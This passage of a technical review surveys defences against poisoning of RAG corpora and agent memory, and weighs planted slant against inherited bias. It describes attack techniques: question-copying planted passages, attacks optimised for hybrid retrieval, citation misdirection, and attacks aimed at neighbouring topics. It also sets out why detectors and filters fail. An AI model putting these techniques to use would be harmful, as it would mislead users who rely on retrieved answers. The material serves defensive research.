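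Let P be the share of questions on which the defence removed the target answer under attack, and J the share on which the target answer appeared only after they switched the defence on. The net reduction is

N = P − J

Comparing success rates shows only the net change. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60.

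Searching for the target answer's words also counts an attack as successful when the answer says something like "one source names Tim Cook, but this appears to be false". Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed and found that 16 of the 20 prevented cases were real, but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones were. In the other 14, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it.

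GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the target. Each cell in the table gives the number of answers out of 100 that contained the target's words, followed by the number judged to endorse it. "Keyword voting" is a version of RobustRAG, and "cautious prompt" is an instruction to the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Dataset, planted passages | No defence | Keyword voting | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
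|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 60 / 35 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 | 60 / 11 |
| HotpotQA, five | 96 / 77 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 | 32 / 9 |
| Natural Questions, one | 64 / 42 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 7 |
| Natural Questions, five | 92 / 59 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 | 14 / 2 |

TrustRAG is the best defence in every row when scored by judged endorsement, even in the HotpotQA test where it had seemed useless by word matching. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, keyword voting looks slightly better than TrustRAG by word matching but clearly worse by endorsement. The cautious prompt is the easiest defence to add, but with one planted passage it made results worse on both datasets by both measures.

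Dahal and Xiong also measured H, the change in target answers when nothing had been planted. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG raised these from 17 to 29 out of 100, so H was 12 percentage points. Some researchers might compare how much planting raises the success rate with and without a defence, which gives

Γ = N + H

With one planted passage, TrustRAG's N was 0 and its Γ was 12. The score was positive only because there were more target answers in the clean system, which is not an improvement.

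The endorsement figures are limited by the judge's reliability. On the first row of the table, the judge was uncertain about nine undefended answers and ten from TrustRAG, and the table doesn't count these as endorsements. Counting all ten for TrustRAG would raise its total to 21, still well below the 35 without a defence. In a check of 95 answers against human labels, the judge agreed on 64, disagreed on five and was uncertain about 26. The check deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary answers may be higher.

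It is less clear whether TrustRAG's answers were useful. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted documents, the judge could not classify 147 of its answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 for the undefended system. TrustRAG's answers were typically about 170 words long, and some may have avoided the false claim by giving no definite answer.

*Joint-GCG*, an attack study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also counts answers that contain the target, because earlier work found negligible differences between this method and human evaluation. That is a poor assumption once a defence makes the model discuss conflicting evidence, though it may hold for short answers to direct questions. Dahal and Xiong found a large gap even without a defence. Small errors in handling the answers also matter. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of the keyword-voting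 answers and counted 23 targets on HotpotQA, while the full answers contained 60.

These tests used adapted versions of RobustRAG and TrustRAG, so the scores shouldn't replace those in the original papers. The case for separating mentions from endorsements doesn't depend on the exact scores.

### One planted passage or five

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use only retrieval scores and refuse to answer if the scores seem abnormal. A planted passage that copies the question often scores far above the genuine ones. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean questions. The detector caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA answers that contained the target when there was one planted passage, but none of 96 when there were five.

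The detector failed because the five planted passages filled the top five and all had similarly high scores, so the gap between scores disappeared. On Natural Questions, its detections fell from 32 of 64 to one of 92. It also failed with another language model and when the retriever calculated similarity differently.

TrustRAG's clustering has the opposite weakness, since it needs several similar passages to find a cluster. A defender who doesn't know how many documents the attacker has planted would need both kinds of check. Removing most of the planted passages may not be enough. In all 96 HotpotQA cases with five planted passages, at least one of the five could produce the target answer when it was the only passage left in the context. A filter therefore has to catch every planted passage or find genuine passages to put beside those it misses.

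Dahal and Xiong also tried a subtler attack, in which the planted passage is meant to produce a false answer only when the model combines it with a genuine passage. In 311 attempts with Llama 3 8B, the false answer appeared 27 times, but only seven of those cases needed both passages. A 70-billion-parameter model produced no such cases. TrustRAG stopped six of the seven but raised the total number of responses containing the false answer from 27 to 37, though some of those responses may have been rejecting it.

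### Different corpora and informed attackers

A filter tuned on Wikipedia may be almost useless on a specialised corpus. Thornton tested a detector that flags documents with unusual words. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.40 on Wikipedia articles and 0.01 on posts from Security Stack Exchange. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but are common in security posts.

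Another detector compared how often the system retrieved each document for sensitive questions and for harmless ones. It held up better, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.17, because it didn't depend on vocabulary. But with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 10,000, it found only about 17% of the planted documents on the security site, compared with about 67% on Wikipedia. The samples were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

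Thornton also changed the retriever so that it combined embedding similarity with BM25 keyword scores:

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

where v and b are the two scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance. On the security posts, this cut the share of attacks in which both planted documents were retrieved from 38% to zero. The attacker had optimised the documents only for embeddings, and they lacked the right keywords. When Thornton optimised them for both scores, the retriever returned both documents every time. Between 20% and 44% of these attacks also stayed hidden from harmless questions. Combined retrieval shouldn't do much against PoisonedRAG, because a text that opens with the user's question already contains all its keywords.

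Few of the other defences have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS against attackers who know its design but not its settings, and left attackers who know its second embedding model or its thresholds for later work. Dekel and colleagues let an attacker revise a document after seeing SDAG's answer, and SDAG still did better than ordinary attention. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing RevPRAG's code may help attackers adapt to it. RobustRAG's guarantee is the only one of these results that covers every possible attack within its limits.

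Bin Munir and colleagues tested TrustRAG and TRIS against reworded attacks on 30 questions. TrustRAG let through 20% of attacks with a reworded question, and TRIS let through 27%. When the attacker also varied the false passages, the figures rose to 30% and 33%. The two defences differed by only one or two questions in each test, and both were much weaker against these simple changes than their headline results suggest.

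### Questions of opinion

FilterRAG, TRIS, SDAG and TrustRAG were developed and tested on factual questions with short answers, and Dahal and Xiong also used such questions. Edemacu and colleagues say they didn't test their filters on attacks that shift opinions across a topic. RobustRAG's tests included writing biographies, which are longer but still mostly factual. Tan and colleagues tried RevPRAG on 3,000 open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last, and it caught at least 98% of manipulated answers. However, they counted an attack as successful when the answer closely resembled a target text, a much larger change than a slight shift from neutral to supportive.

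Accurate but one-sided documents avoid most of the signs these defences check for, because they needn't copy the question, contradict what the model learned in training or resemble one another. Wu and Saxena's BiasDef is an exception among the filters because it scores passages by how one-sided they are.

Voting has a different problem, because the majority depends on which documents the retriever returned, not on which side is right. If separate answers to "Should governments regulate carbon emissions more strictly?" split two to one, one more document for the minority side in the top three is enough to make it the majority. FlippedRAG added about that many.

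## Can a defender tell a planted slant from an inherited one?

A writer's purpose doesn't affect the retriever's scores, and it isn't part of the text the model reads. If a seller of hydroxychloroquine and a mistaken doctor publish the same paragraph in favour of the drug, a detector that reads only the paragraph can't distinguish the two cases.

In practice, attackers and honest writers seldom produce identical text, so the wording can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule,

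P(planted | text) / P(honest | text) = [P(text | planted) / P(text | honest)] × [P(planted) / P(honest)]

The first fraction on the right shows how much more often attackers write such a text than honest people do. It is high for a passage that copies a user's exact question and then gives a false answer. But attackers can bring it close to 1 by imitating ordinary pages. The defender can then rely only on the last fraction, the odds before anyone read the text, which are very low for most subjects.

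Knowing whether a text is true isn't enough to tell whether its slant was planted or inherited. Honest writers make many mistakes, and Wu and Saxena's planted passages did better than ordinary ones in an automated fact check.

### Lean and shift

The word "slant" can refer to two different quantities. The lean of a corpus is how far the retrieved documents are from some standard of balance. The shift is how far added documents have moved them. If m(D) is the average stance of the top-k documents from corpus D, b is the stance that counts as balanced, and A is a set of added documents, then

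lean = m(D) − b

shift = m(D ∪ A) − m(D)

For example, a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Stances run from −1 (fully opposed) through 0 (balanced) to 1 (fully in favour). Somebody plants two passages with a stance of −0.8, which push the fourth and fifth documents out of the top five.

| | Stances of the top five | Average | Distance from balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
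| After planting | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.8, −0.8 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The shift is −0.08 − 0.2 = −0.28, which is larger than the original lean. But an auditor who compared each average with zero would score the poisoned corpus as fairer, because −0.08 is closer to zero than 0.2. If the attacker had planted passages at 0.8 instead, the average would have risen to 0.56 and the audit would have flagged the corpus. Even then, the audit couldn't have shown that anyone had planted passages, since a corpus can average 0.56 without them.

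Averages also don't show how the documents are spread out. After planting, a wide gap opens between 0.2 and −0.8. An auditor who plotted the stances would notice it, but it wouldn't prove planting, because many real debates also divide into two camps.

To measure the shift, a defender needs a copy of the corpus from before the documents arrived. A company can keep dated copies of its index and run the same questions on each. The comparison would show when the answers moved and which new documents moved them, but not why somebody added those documents. A large shift can be welcome and involve no attacker. For example, if the clinic that collected early hydroxychloroquine studies finally added the large trials, its assistant's answers would move sharply against the drug.

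Wu and Saxena define the harm of their attack, which they call epistemic bias, as a shift:

B = average PS over R_k(D ∪ D_adv) − average PS over R_k(D)

PS is the polarization score, R_k gives the top-k passages, and D_adv is the set of passages the attacker added. The researchers measure the shift in the answer the same way, so they don't have to define a neutral answer.

The definition measures damage well, but it can't identify an attack. Somebody has to know which passages belong in D_adv before using the formula, and honest additions with the same stances would produce the same number. Wu and Saxena describe the threat as covert, unauthorised and external, but the formula has no terms for these properties. The definition also leaves out any slant the corpus had from the start. A corpus that has always held only one side's documents has an epistemic bias of zero. The same is true if an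 administrator has deleted the other side's documents, because the formula covers only documents an attacker adds.

### Signals of coordination

A defender can also look for evidence outside the text, such as when documents appeared, who published them and which questions retrieve them, but each of these signals has innocent explanations.

| Signal | How planting produces it | How it arises without an attacker |
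|---|---|---|
| A document ranks unusually high | The attacker wrote it to match the question | A help page answers that exact question |
| Many similar documents appear within days | One writer publishes several versions | Newspapers print the same agency report |
| Several accounts share an owner | A marketing agency runs them | A publisher owns several magazines |
| A document comes up for only a few questions | The attacker targeted those questions | The subject is obscure |
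| The source is new or unknown | The attacker has no access to established sites | Many honest writers have small websites |

A high rank alone is weak evidence of planting. Taghavi and colleagues found that some subjects come up consistently and others hardly ever, even with no attacker involved.

Wu and Saxena's filter, BiasDef, combines rank with stance. It gives each candidate passage two numbers, its similarity to the question and its polarization score. It then tries different similarity cut-offs and chooses the one where the stances above and below it differ most. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

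KL(L ‖ R) = Σ L(y) log( L(y) / R(y) )

where L(y) and R(y) are the shares of passages with polarization score y below and above the cut-off. The divergence is zero when both groups have the same mix of stances. BiasDef discards everything above the cut-off, on the assumption that planted passages are closer to the question than genuine ones and have a different range of stances.

Wu and Saxena prove that BiasDef makes no mistakes if every planted passage is closer to the question than every genuine one. In their main tests, where that wasn't always true, it kept all the planted passages out of the top five for more than 70% of questions. But BiasDef doesn't check whether an attack has happened, so even on a clean corpus it chooses a cut-off and discards the passages closest to the question. With nothing planted, the retriever's score for finding relevant genuine passages fell from 0.64 to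 0.56. If a retriever favoured one side's vocabulary, that side's honest documents would cluster at the top, and BiasDef would probably discard them as planted.

The number of questions that retrieve a document is most informative when it is very high or very low. Zhong and colleagues' gibberish passages came up for most questions regardless of subject, which an honest document is unlikely to do. PoisonedRAG's texts came up for almost nothing except their target questions, but an honest article about a small village also comes up for very few questions.

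A burst of similar documents is better evidence of planting when no event explains it. When a regulator withdraws a drug, hundreds of near-identical articles may appear that afternoon. The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought appeared within 28 minutes and promoted a research technique that didn't exist, so no news event could account for them.

Combining signals helps. Tang and colleagues, for example, looked for accounts that promoted the same obscure brands within a day of one another. But the signals aren't independent, because an ordinary product launch can produce a burst of articles about one product from accounts that share an agency. A defender who counted the timing, the shared product and the shared agency as three separate pieces of evidence would be too confident.

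Coordination also doesn't reveal whether a campaign is aimed at chatbots, which is still uncertain for the Pravda network.

A defender may learn more by watching how publishers respond to countermeasures. The promotional network in China switched formats after a television exposé, whereas an outdated guideline doesn't come back in a new format after somebody deletes it. Honest marketers also change their methods when the rules change, so the defender would have to check whether the new pages repeat the same false or hidden claims.

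### Ranking by provenance

Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who added it and when. A system with this record can favour documents from trusted sources without judging their content. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this approach on an AI agent's memory, which is a retrieval corpus that grows as the agent works.

The memory held about 250 rounds of conversation for each of 120 test questions. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary words. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchange gave the number as 15. The exchanges reused the question's key words, but the attacker didn't tune them to the retriever. The 360 exchanges made up about 1.2% of the corpus and cut the accuracy of the answers from 85% to 30%.

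The memory system, Aegis, screens everything before storing it. In its strongest configuration, the screen caught 83% of hidden instructions in one test collection and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83% with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate comes from a version without the language-model classifier, and that version caught only 62%.) Screening rejected none of the 360 planted exchanges. Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of the same kind wouldn't help, because a wrong number of playlists looks like a right one. A detector that compared new memories with old ones could flag the contradiction, but it couldn't determine which number was current, because people add and delete playlists.

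That left the ranking. Aegis scores a stored memory m for a question q as

score = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + other terms

where τ is 0 for memories from untrusted channels, such as web pages, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks one of the user's own when its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 · w_t / w_s

In the released version, w_t was 0.15 and w_s was 0.60, so an advantage of 0.175 was enough. The planted exchanges had an advantage of 0.32. Karunanidhi then tried a stronger setting, with w_t at 0.35 and w_s at 0.45, which raised the required advantage to 0.544. The table shows answer accuracy in three versions of the corpus.

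| What carried the "untrusted" label | Provenance ignored | Released setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the planted exchanges | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| Planted exchanges and many harmless ones | 32% | – | 70% |
| The genuine evidence, with nothing planted | 86% | – | 4% |

The released setting made no statistically detectable difference. The stronger setting helped even in the second corpus, where about 94% of the untrusted material was harmless. But the test questions never depended on that harmless material, so removing it also removed distractions. In the third corpus, the evidence came through an untrusted channel, and none reached the model for any of the 120 questions. About 96% of the answers were explicit statements that the information was missing, which is better than a confident error.

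Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this weight is usable, because any weight strong enough to stop an attacker would also exclude honest material from the same channel. The experiment tested only two settings, so the conclusion about those in between rests on the arithmetic. Even at the stronger setting, planted exchanges still took up 8.8% of the context in the first corpus, compared with 20% without the defence.

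The proposed alternative is to limit how much of the context untrusted material can fill. Karunanidhi hasn't tested this, and choosing the limit would be difficult. The system retrieved 15 memories per question, so a limit of one-fifth would have let in all three planted exchanges.

A provenance label records the channel a document came through, which is only loosely related to the intent behind it. On the open web, most honest evidence comes from the same kinds of sources as planted documents, so a search tool limited to a short list of trusted sites could end up like the third corpus. A file planted by a company insider has a trusted label from the start. Karunanidhi also assumes that attackers can't change the labels on their documents, but cites an argument by Yedidel Louck that they can. For example, if an agent summarises an untrusted web page and stores the summary as its own work,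 the false claim may acquire a more trusted label.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A defender who checks the sources cited in a wrong answer can end up investigating the wrong documents. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) showed this with planted documents, each designed to make a model give a false answer and credit a trusted source that didn't support it. The rate of wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%, even though documents with the right answer were still in the context. On the model most inclined to cite sources, the attack produced both the false answer and the misplaced citation 64% of the time, without giving the model any instructions.

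Guo found the real source by deleting documents one at a time and measuring how much the model's answer changed:

Δᵢ = KL( p(answer | Q, S) ‖ p(answer | Q, S without Sᵢ) )

Here, Q is the question, S is the set of retrieved documents and Sᵢ is the deleted document. The planted document had the most influence in every case measured. A defender who removed only the cited document would have deleted an accurate source and left the planted one in place.

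Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, extend the search beyond the documents the model received. Their system, RAGOrigin, starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and splits the ranking into groups the size of the top-k. The model answers from each group in turn until half of the groups tried have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen documents to examine, including planted ones that ranked just below the top-k and could cause the same error later.

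RAGOrigin then gives each document u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = ( ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u) ) / 3

ES is the document's similarity to the question. SC measures how well a second language model can predict the words of the question after reading the document, and GC measures how well the same model can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts all three on the same scale and averages them. It then divides the documents into two clusters by score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

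In tests with nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine documents it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. Deleting the flagged documents cut the attacks' success rates from 69–100% to at most 1%. RAGOrigin also worked well against attackers who knew its design and added harmless or misleading text to their documents. Tracing took about two seconds per question on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors.

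These results are impressive for finding the documents behind a wrong answer, but planted documents had caused every wrong answer in these tests. The clustering step always puts some documents in the higher group, whatever their origin. If three articles that nobody had planted repeated an outdated figure, RAGOrigin would probably label them as poisoned. Forcing documents into two groups can also make the method miss planted ones. When the researchers limited the search to the top five documents, it missed 48% of black-box PoisonedRAG's texts, probably because all five were often planted and it had to label some of them as unpoisoned.

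The researchers have a check for errors that nobody planted. They ask the model the same question without any documents, and if it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This check identified 97% of the wrong answers they collected from systems with nothing planted. It separates the model's errors from the corpus's, but an honest mistake in the corpus would still go on to the tracing stage. The check could also miss an attack that planted a misconception the model already had.

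RAGOrigin also depends on honest reports. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong so that the operator deletes the genuine documents behind it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person review each case. Slanted opinions may be harder to catch, because somebody who reads a slightly one-sided answer about car bans may not notice anything to report. RAGOrigin was just as accurate on a dataset of open-ended questions, but the attacks in that test still aimed at a particular answer.

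TRACE doesn't need a report, because it runs before the model answers. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, the defender picks a short phrase that might begin an answer, then calculates how strongly each token in the retrieved documents affects the probability of that phrase:

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖

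Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ, the embedding of token i, and y is the phrase. TRACE looks for influential words or phrases that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each one as the expected answer, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks across three models and three datasets, and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 100 were under attack, only about one alarm in 16 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first check before a more careful one. TRACE also often found the attacker's chosen answer, which could help an investigator search for related documents.

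The most relevant test for inherited bias used genuine documents that agreed with one another. The researchers found 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and ran TRACE on them with three models. The false alarm rate rose to 39%, and in 31% of all these tests TRACE flagged the correct answer as the suspicious one. A good retriever should find several documents that agree on a well-documented fact, but PoisonedRAG also plants several documents that agree on an answer. Chen and colleagues say that TRACE can't determine whether a consensus is benign or malicious. It can also miss an attacker who plants only one document, because then nothing has to recur across documents.

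### Official definitions and borderline cases

Security guidance usually defines poisoning as intentional. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, defines data poisoning in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Of these three kinds of data, embedding data is the closest to a retrieval corpus. OWASP classes data poisoning as an attack on integrity, and its definition covers bias only when somebody has manipulated the data to create it.

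NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy of attacks and ways to reduce them, organised by the stage at which an attack happens and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is sensible for planning a defence, but because the scheme starts with an attacker, it is little help in deciding whether a slant was planted.

The definition used so far, adding documents in order to change a system's answers, is also hard to apply in some cases. The table shows how it applies to some invented examples.

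| Case | Aimed at AI answers? | Hides who is behind it? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity's leaflet for voters, which a search tool later indexes | No | No | Inherited bias |
| A shop's accurate help page, written so that chatbots will quote it | Yes | No | Ordinary marketing |
| Paid product rankings from accounts that look independent | Yes | Yes | Planted |
| Paid product rankings that predate AI search | No | Yes | Inherited bias, though deceptive |
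| An old refund policy that an employee uploads by mistake | No | No | Inherited bias |

The shop's help page literally meets the definition of corpus poisoning, but few people would call it an attack. Wu and Saxena's words "covert" and "unauthorised" help to exclude it. "Unauthorised" has a clear meaning in a company corpus, because somebody decides who may upload files. On the open web, nobody needs permission to publish, so whether a page counts as an attack depends mostly on whether it is covert.

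Advocacy is harder to classify because a campaign group can be open about its identity and views. Suppose a group publishes 500 signed pages, each written to match a question people might ask a chatbot about car bans. Its pages may displace every other view from the top five results, and the chatbot's users may never learn that all five came from one organisation. Whether this is campaigning or poisoning depends on whether one objects to deception or to displacement. Wu and Saxena's formula measures only displacement.

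Retracted research shows how the same text can move from one category to the other. In May 2020, the *Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, then retracted it within two weeks because its authors could no longer vouch for the data. A small French study that had helped popularise the drug was not retracted until December 2024. The errors favoured opposite sides, and copies saved before the retractions carry no warning. Any effect of either paper on a language model is inherited bias, whatever one thinks of the researchers' conduct. A defender can remove both papers because they were retracted, without deciding what anyone intended.

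If a seller of the drug reposted the French study today to influence chatbots, the repost would be a planted document. A blogger might then make the honest mistake of copying it, but the copy would exist only because the seller had planted the text.

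## Do remedies for inherited bias work against an attacker, and the reverse?

A defender who can't tell whether somebody planted a slant may not be able to rely on one remedy for both cases, because an attacker can react to it. If the clinic with the early hydroxychloroquine studies adds the missing trials, the old articles don't change in response. But a seller of the drug can read the clinic's new answers and publish more pages.

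### Average case and worst case

Remedies for inherited bias mostly aim at an average. FARO, the reranking algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, chooses documents so that the predicted bias over a whole set of questions stays within a tolerance τ:

| (1/|Q|) Σ r(q) | ≤ τ

Q is the set of questions, and r(q) is −1 for a liberal answer, 1 for a conservative one and 0 for a refusal. The rule limits only the average of these scores, not any single answer. With 200 political questions, changing one answer from conservative to liberal moves the average by 2/200, or 0.01. The tolerance was 0.1, so if the average started at zero, an attacker could flip ten answers this way without breaking the rule.

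An average is still a reasonable target for inherited bias. Nobody chose which questions the corpus would get wrong, so a random sample of users' questions gives a fair estimate of the damage. An attacker does choose, and may care about only one question. The defender then needs a bound that holds for every question the attacker might pick and everything they might plant:

max over q in T, max over |A| ≤ m, of | r(q; D ∪ A) − r(q; D) | ≤ τ

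T is the set of possible targets, D is the clean corpus and A is any set of up to m planted documents. RobustRAG's guarantee is of this kind, although it protects correct answers instead of limiting bias.

DiscourseFlip, an attack by Gong and colleagues, targets a network of related questions, so protecting only the obvious ones may not stop it. An attacker who wants people to believe in an AI stock bubble can leave that question alone and plant documents about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. In the researchers' tests, a safeguard that told the model to stay neutral on the main topic worked well against most earlier attacks, which target that topic directly. But DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its coverage (the share of questions on which it changed the answer's stance) and 45% of its average stance shift. The same safeguard would be more dependable against a model's own bias on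 the main topic, because that bias wouldn't move to neighbouring topics in response.

Defences built for attackers can also be average-case defences in practice. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested ten filters that judge each document separately, using four corpora and four families of attack. The filters' success depended on how the planted texts were made, particularly whether they contained the target question word for word. Removing one such cue could ruin a filter's decisions while its ranking still looked good. For example, the filter might still give planted texts higher suspicion scores than genuine ones, but too low to cross its fixed threshold. An attacker who knew about the researchers' own detector defeated it, so they do not claim it as a defence.

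### Diversity reranking

If the retrieved documents all make the same point, an obvious remedy is to ask for more variety. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds the list one document at a time. At each step it picks the candidate d with the highest value of

λ · Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(d, dⱼ)

where q is the question and the maximum covers the documents dⱼ already on the list. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises repetition. A common choice for λ is 0.5.

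In this example, with invented numbers, an attacker has planted passages against banning cars from a city centre. One of them, about lost trade for shops, already ranks first.

| Candidate for second place | Similarity to question | Similarity to first passage | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage, also about shops | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.04 |
| Planted passage about disabled access | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
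| Genuine page about cleaner air | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.075 |

MMR drops the near-copy but selects the other planted passage over the genuine page. The two planted passages make different arguments for the same side, and MMR measures only how similar the texts are. Epistemic Bias Injection, the attack by Wu and Saxena, produces such passages because it varies almost everything except the stance.

Wu and Saxena tested three rerankers against their attack: MMR; SMART, which also accounts for contradictions between passages; and the reranker that Wang and colleagues proposed as a defence against BRRA, their own stereotype attack. All three let through fewer planted passages than ordinary retrieval, but more than 19% still got through when five or ten were planted per question.

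The table includes BiasDef, Wu and Saxena's own filter, for comparison. The middle column gives the loss of relevant genuine pages compared with an ordinary, unattacked retriever. The last column is calculated from the ratios Wu and Saxena report between BiasDef and the other methods.

| Method | Relevant pages lost under attack | Share of the answer shift remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15–98% | 100% |
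| Wang and colleagues' reranker | 22–98% | 95% |
| MMR | 47–65% | 68% |
| SMART | 42–65% | 60% |
| BiasDef | 6–25% | 16% |

MMR and SMART therefore lost about half of the useful pages and still left most of the shift. However, they kept more genuine pages as the attacker planted more passages, because a larger planted group contains more repetition to penalise.

Wang and colleagues' reranker instead adds random noise to the question's embedding several times, searches with each noisy version, and favours documents that repeatedly rank near the top. A planted text tuned to one exact embedding should then lose its advantage. Wu and Saxena explain the poor result by saying that noise hardly changes the direction of a vector with hundreds of numbers, so the similarity between the noisy and original questions stays above 0.9. That figure doesn't fit their set-up, in which the noise had the same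 magnitude as the embedding. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the similarity between the noisy and original questions would be about 1/√2, or 0.71.

The ranking would still change very little, because the noise is also nearly at right angles to the document vectors. If the vectors have length 1 and contain 768 numbers, the noise typically changes a document's score by about 1/√768, or 0.04, before a rescaling that affects every document equally. A planted passage that leads by more than that usually keeps its place.

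Wang and colleagues' results are mixed too. In eight tests on gender questions, the reranker reduced the share of stereotyped answers by 17 to 60% in seven and increased it by 11% in one. Adding fairness instructions to the prompt reduced it in all eight. The rates look like fractions such as 7/11 and 5/8, so each test probably involved only about a dozen answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the starting rates implied by these percentages match those the paper reports for ordinary corpus poisoning, not for BRRA, so it is doubtful that the defence faced the full attack, at least with that model.

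### Balancing the stances directly

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that balances the stances of retrieved documents instead of their wording. A small classifier labels the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, searching as far as rank 50 if one kind is missing. It also instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. It does not try to identify planted documents.

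The researchers used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and planted two to seven one-sided passages per topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 prepared passages and judged that the sources supported every verifiable claim, which is better evidence of accuracy than Wu and Saxena's automated check. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 under the largest attack, in which planted passages averaged 18.9% of the argumentative documents on a topic. Each answer scored 1 if it supported the proposal in the question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

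| Documents given to the model | Average stance, support planted | Average stance, opposition planted | Planted documents among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.373 | −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Random five of the top 20 | 0.330 | −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
| MMR | 0.197 | −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Stance quota | 0.153 | 0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |
| Stance quota and instruction | 0.024 | 0.019 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

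MMR let in fewer planted documents than the quota did, but it left much more slant when those documents opposed the proposals. The number of planted documents therefore doesn't reliably predict the slant, which also depends on the documents around them. When the planted documents supported the proposals, the difference between MMR and the quota was small enough to be due to chance.

With nothing planted, the full method left the average stance almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of the arguments at 4.5 out of 5, up from 4.0, with hardly any loss of accuracy. But the original corpus was already nearly balanced, with 738 supporting passages and 740 opposing ones, so this test couldn't show how well the quota corrects an inherited lean. If both sides appear somewhere in the top 50, the quota should correct an inherited lean about as well as it corrected the planted slant, because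 neither the classifier nor the quota uses information about who wrote a document or why.

No one tested an attacker who knew about the quota, but if the labels are right, neither side can normally fill more than two of the five places, however many documents the attacker plants. This limit is close to a worst-case bound, which is the quota's main advantage over MMR.

The labels are the weak point. In one corpus, 64 questions had at least one mislabeled document among the five chosen, and in the other, 49 did. On a question about electronic voting machines, two planted passages supported the machines, but the classifier marked them as opposed because they attacked online voting in harsh language, and the number of planted documents given to the model rose from three to four. This happened by accident, but an attacker could write such passages on purpose.

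A quota can also let in planted documents that would otherwise rank too low. If one side has hardly any genuine pages, two planted ones ranked 40th and 45th may fill its quota. This matters most where the evidence is one-sided for good reason, as it is on hydroxychloroquine. Yang and colleagues limit the method to questions without a single accepted answer, so a developer would first have to decide which questions those are. Their stance score is also an average, like FARO's, so 50 answers slanted one way and 50 slanted the other would cancel out.

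### BiasDef

BiasDef discards all passages above its similarity cut-off instead of balancing them. In Wu and Saxena's tests, this removed 60 to 88% of the shift in answers seen with no defence. The reduction was smallest on Reddit discussions and largest with GPT-4.1 on the Wikipedia corpus. The filter added about half a second per question.

These figures may overstate how well BiasDef works, because the researchers used polarization scores to choose the planted passages, to filter them and to measure the answers. The number of relevant pages retrieved is a more independent measure, and BiasDef kept more of those pages under attack than any of the rerankers did.

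Wu and Saxena's guarantee of perfect filtering depends on every planted passage being closer to the question than every genuine one. Their second theorem allows for a limited sample. The error in the cut-off shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/5)

where n is the number of candidate passages. Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many passages, and the retriever in these tests supplied only 20. A third theorem covers cases in which some planted passages are no closer than genuine ones. The possible error then grows with the overlap.

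BiasDef's second theorem assumes the passages are drawn independently at random from two fixed populations, one genuine and one planted. A real attacker doesn't draw passages at random and may write them after studying the filter. BiasDef's proofs hold only for attackers whose passages have particular statistical properties, so its guarantee is much weaker than RobustRAG's, which holds for any malicious passages up to a fixed number. However, BiasDef's guarantee applies to questions of opinion, for which RobustRAG has no comparable guarantee.

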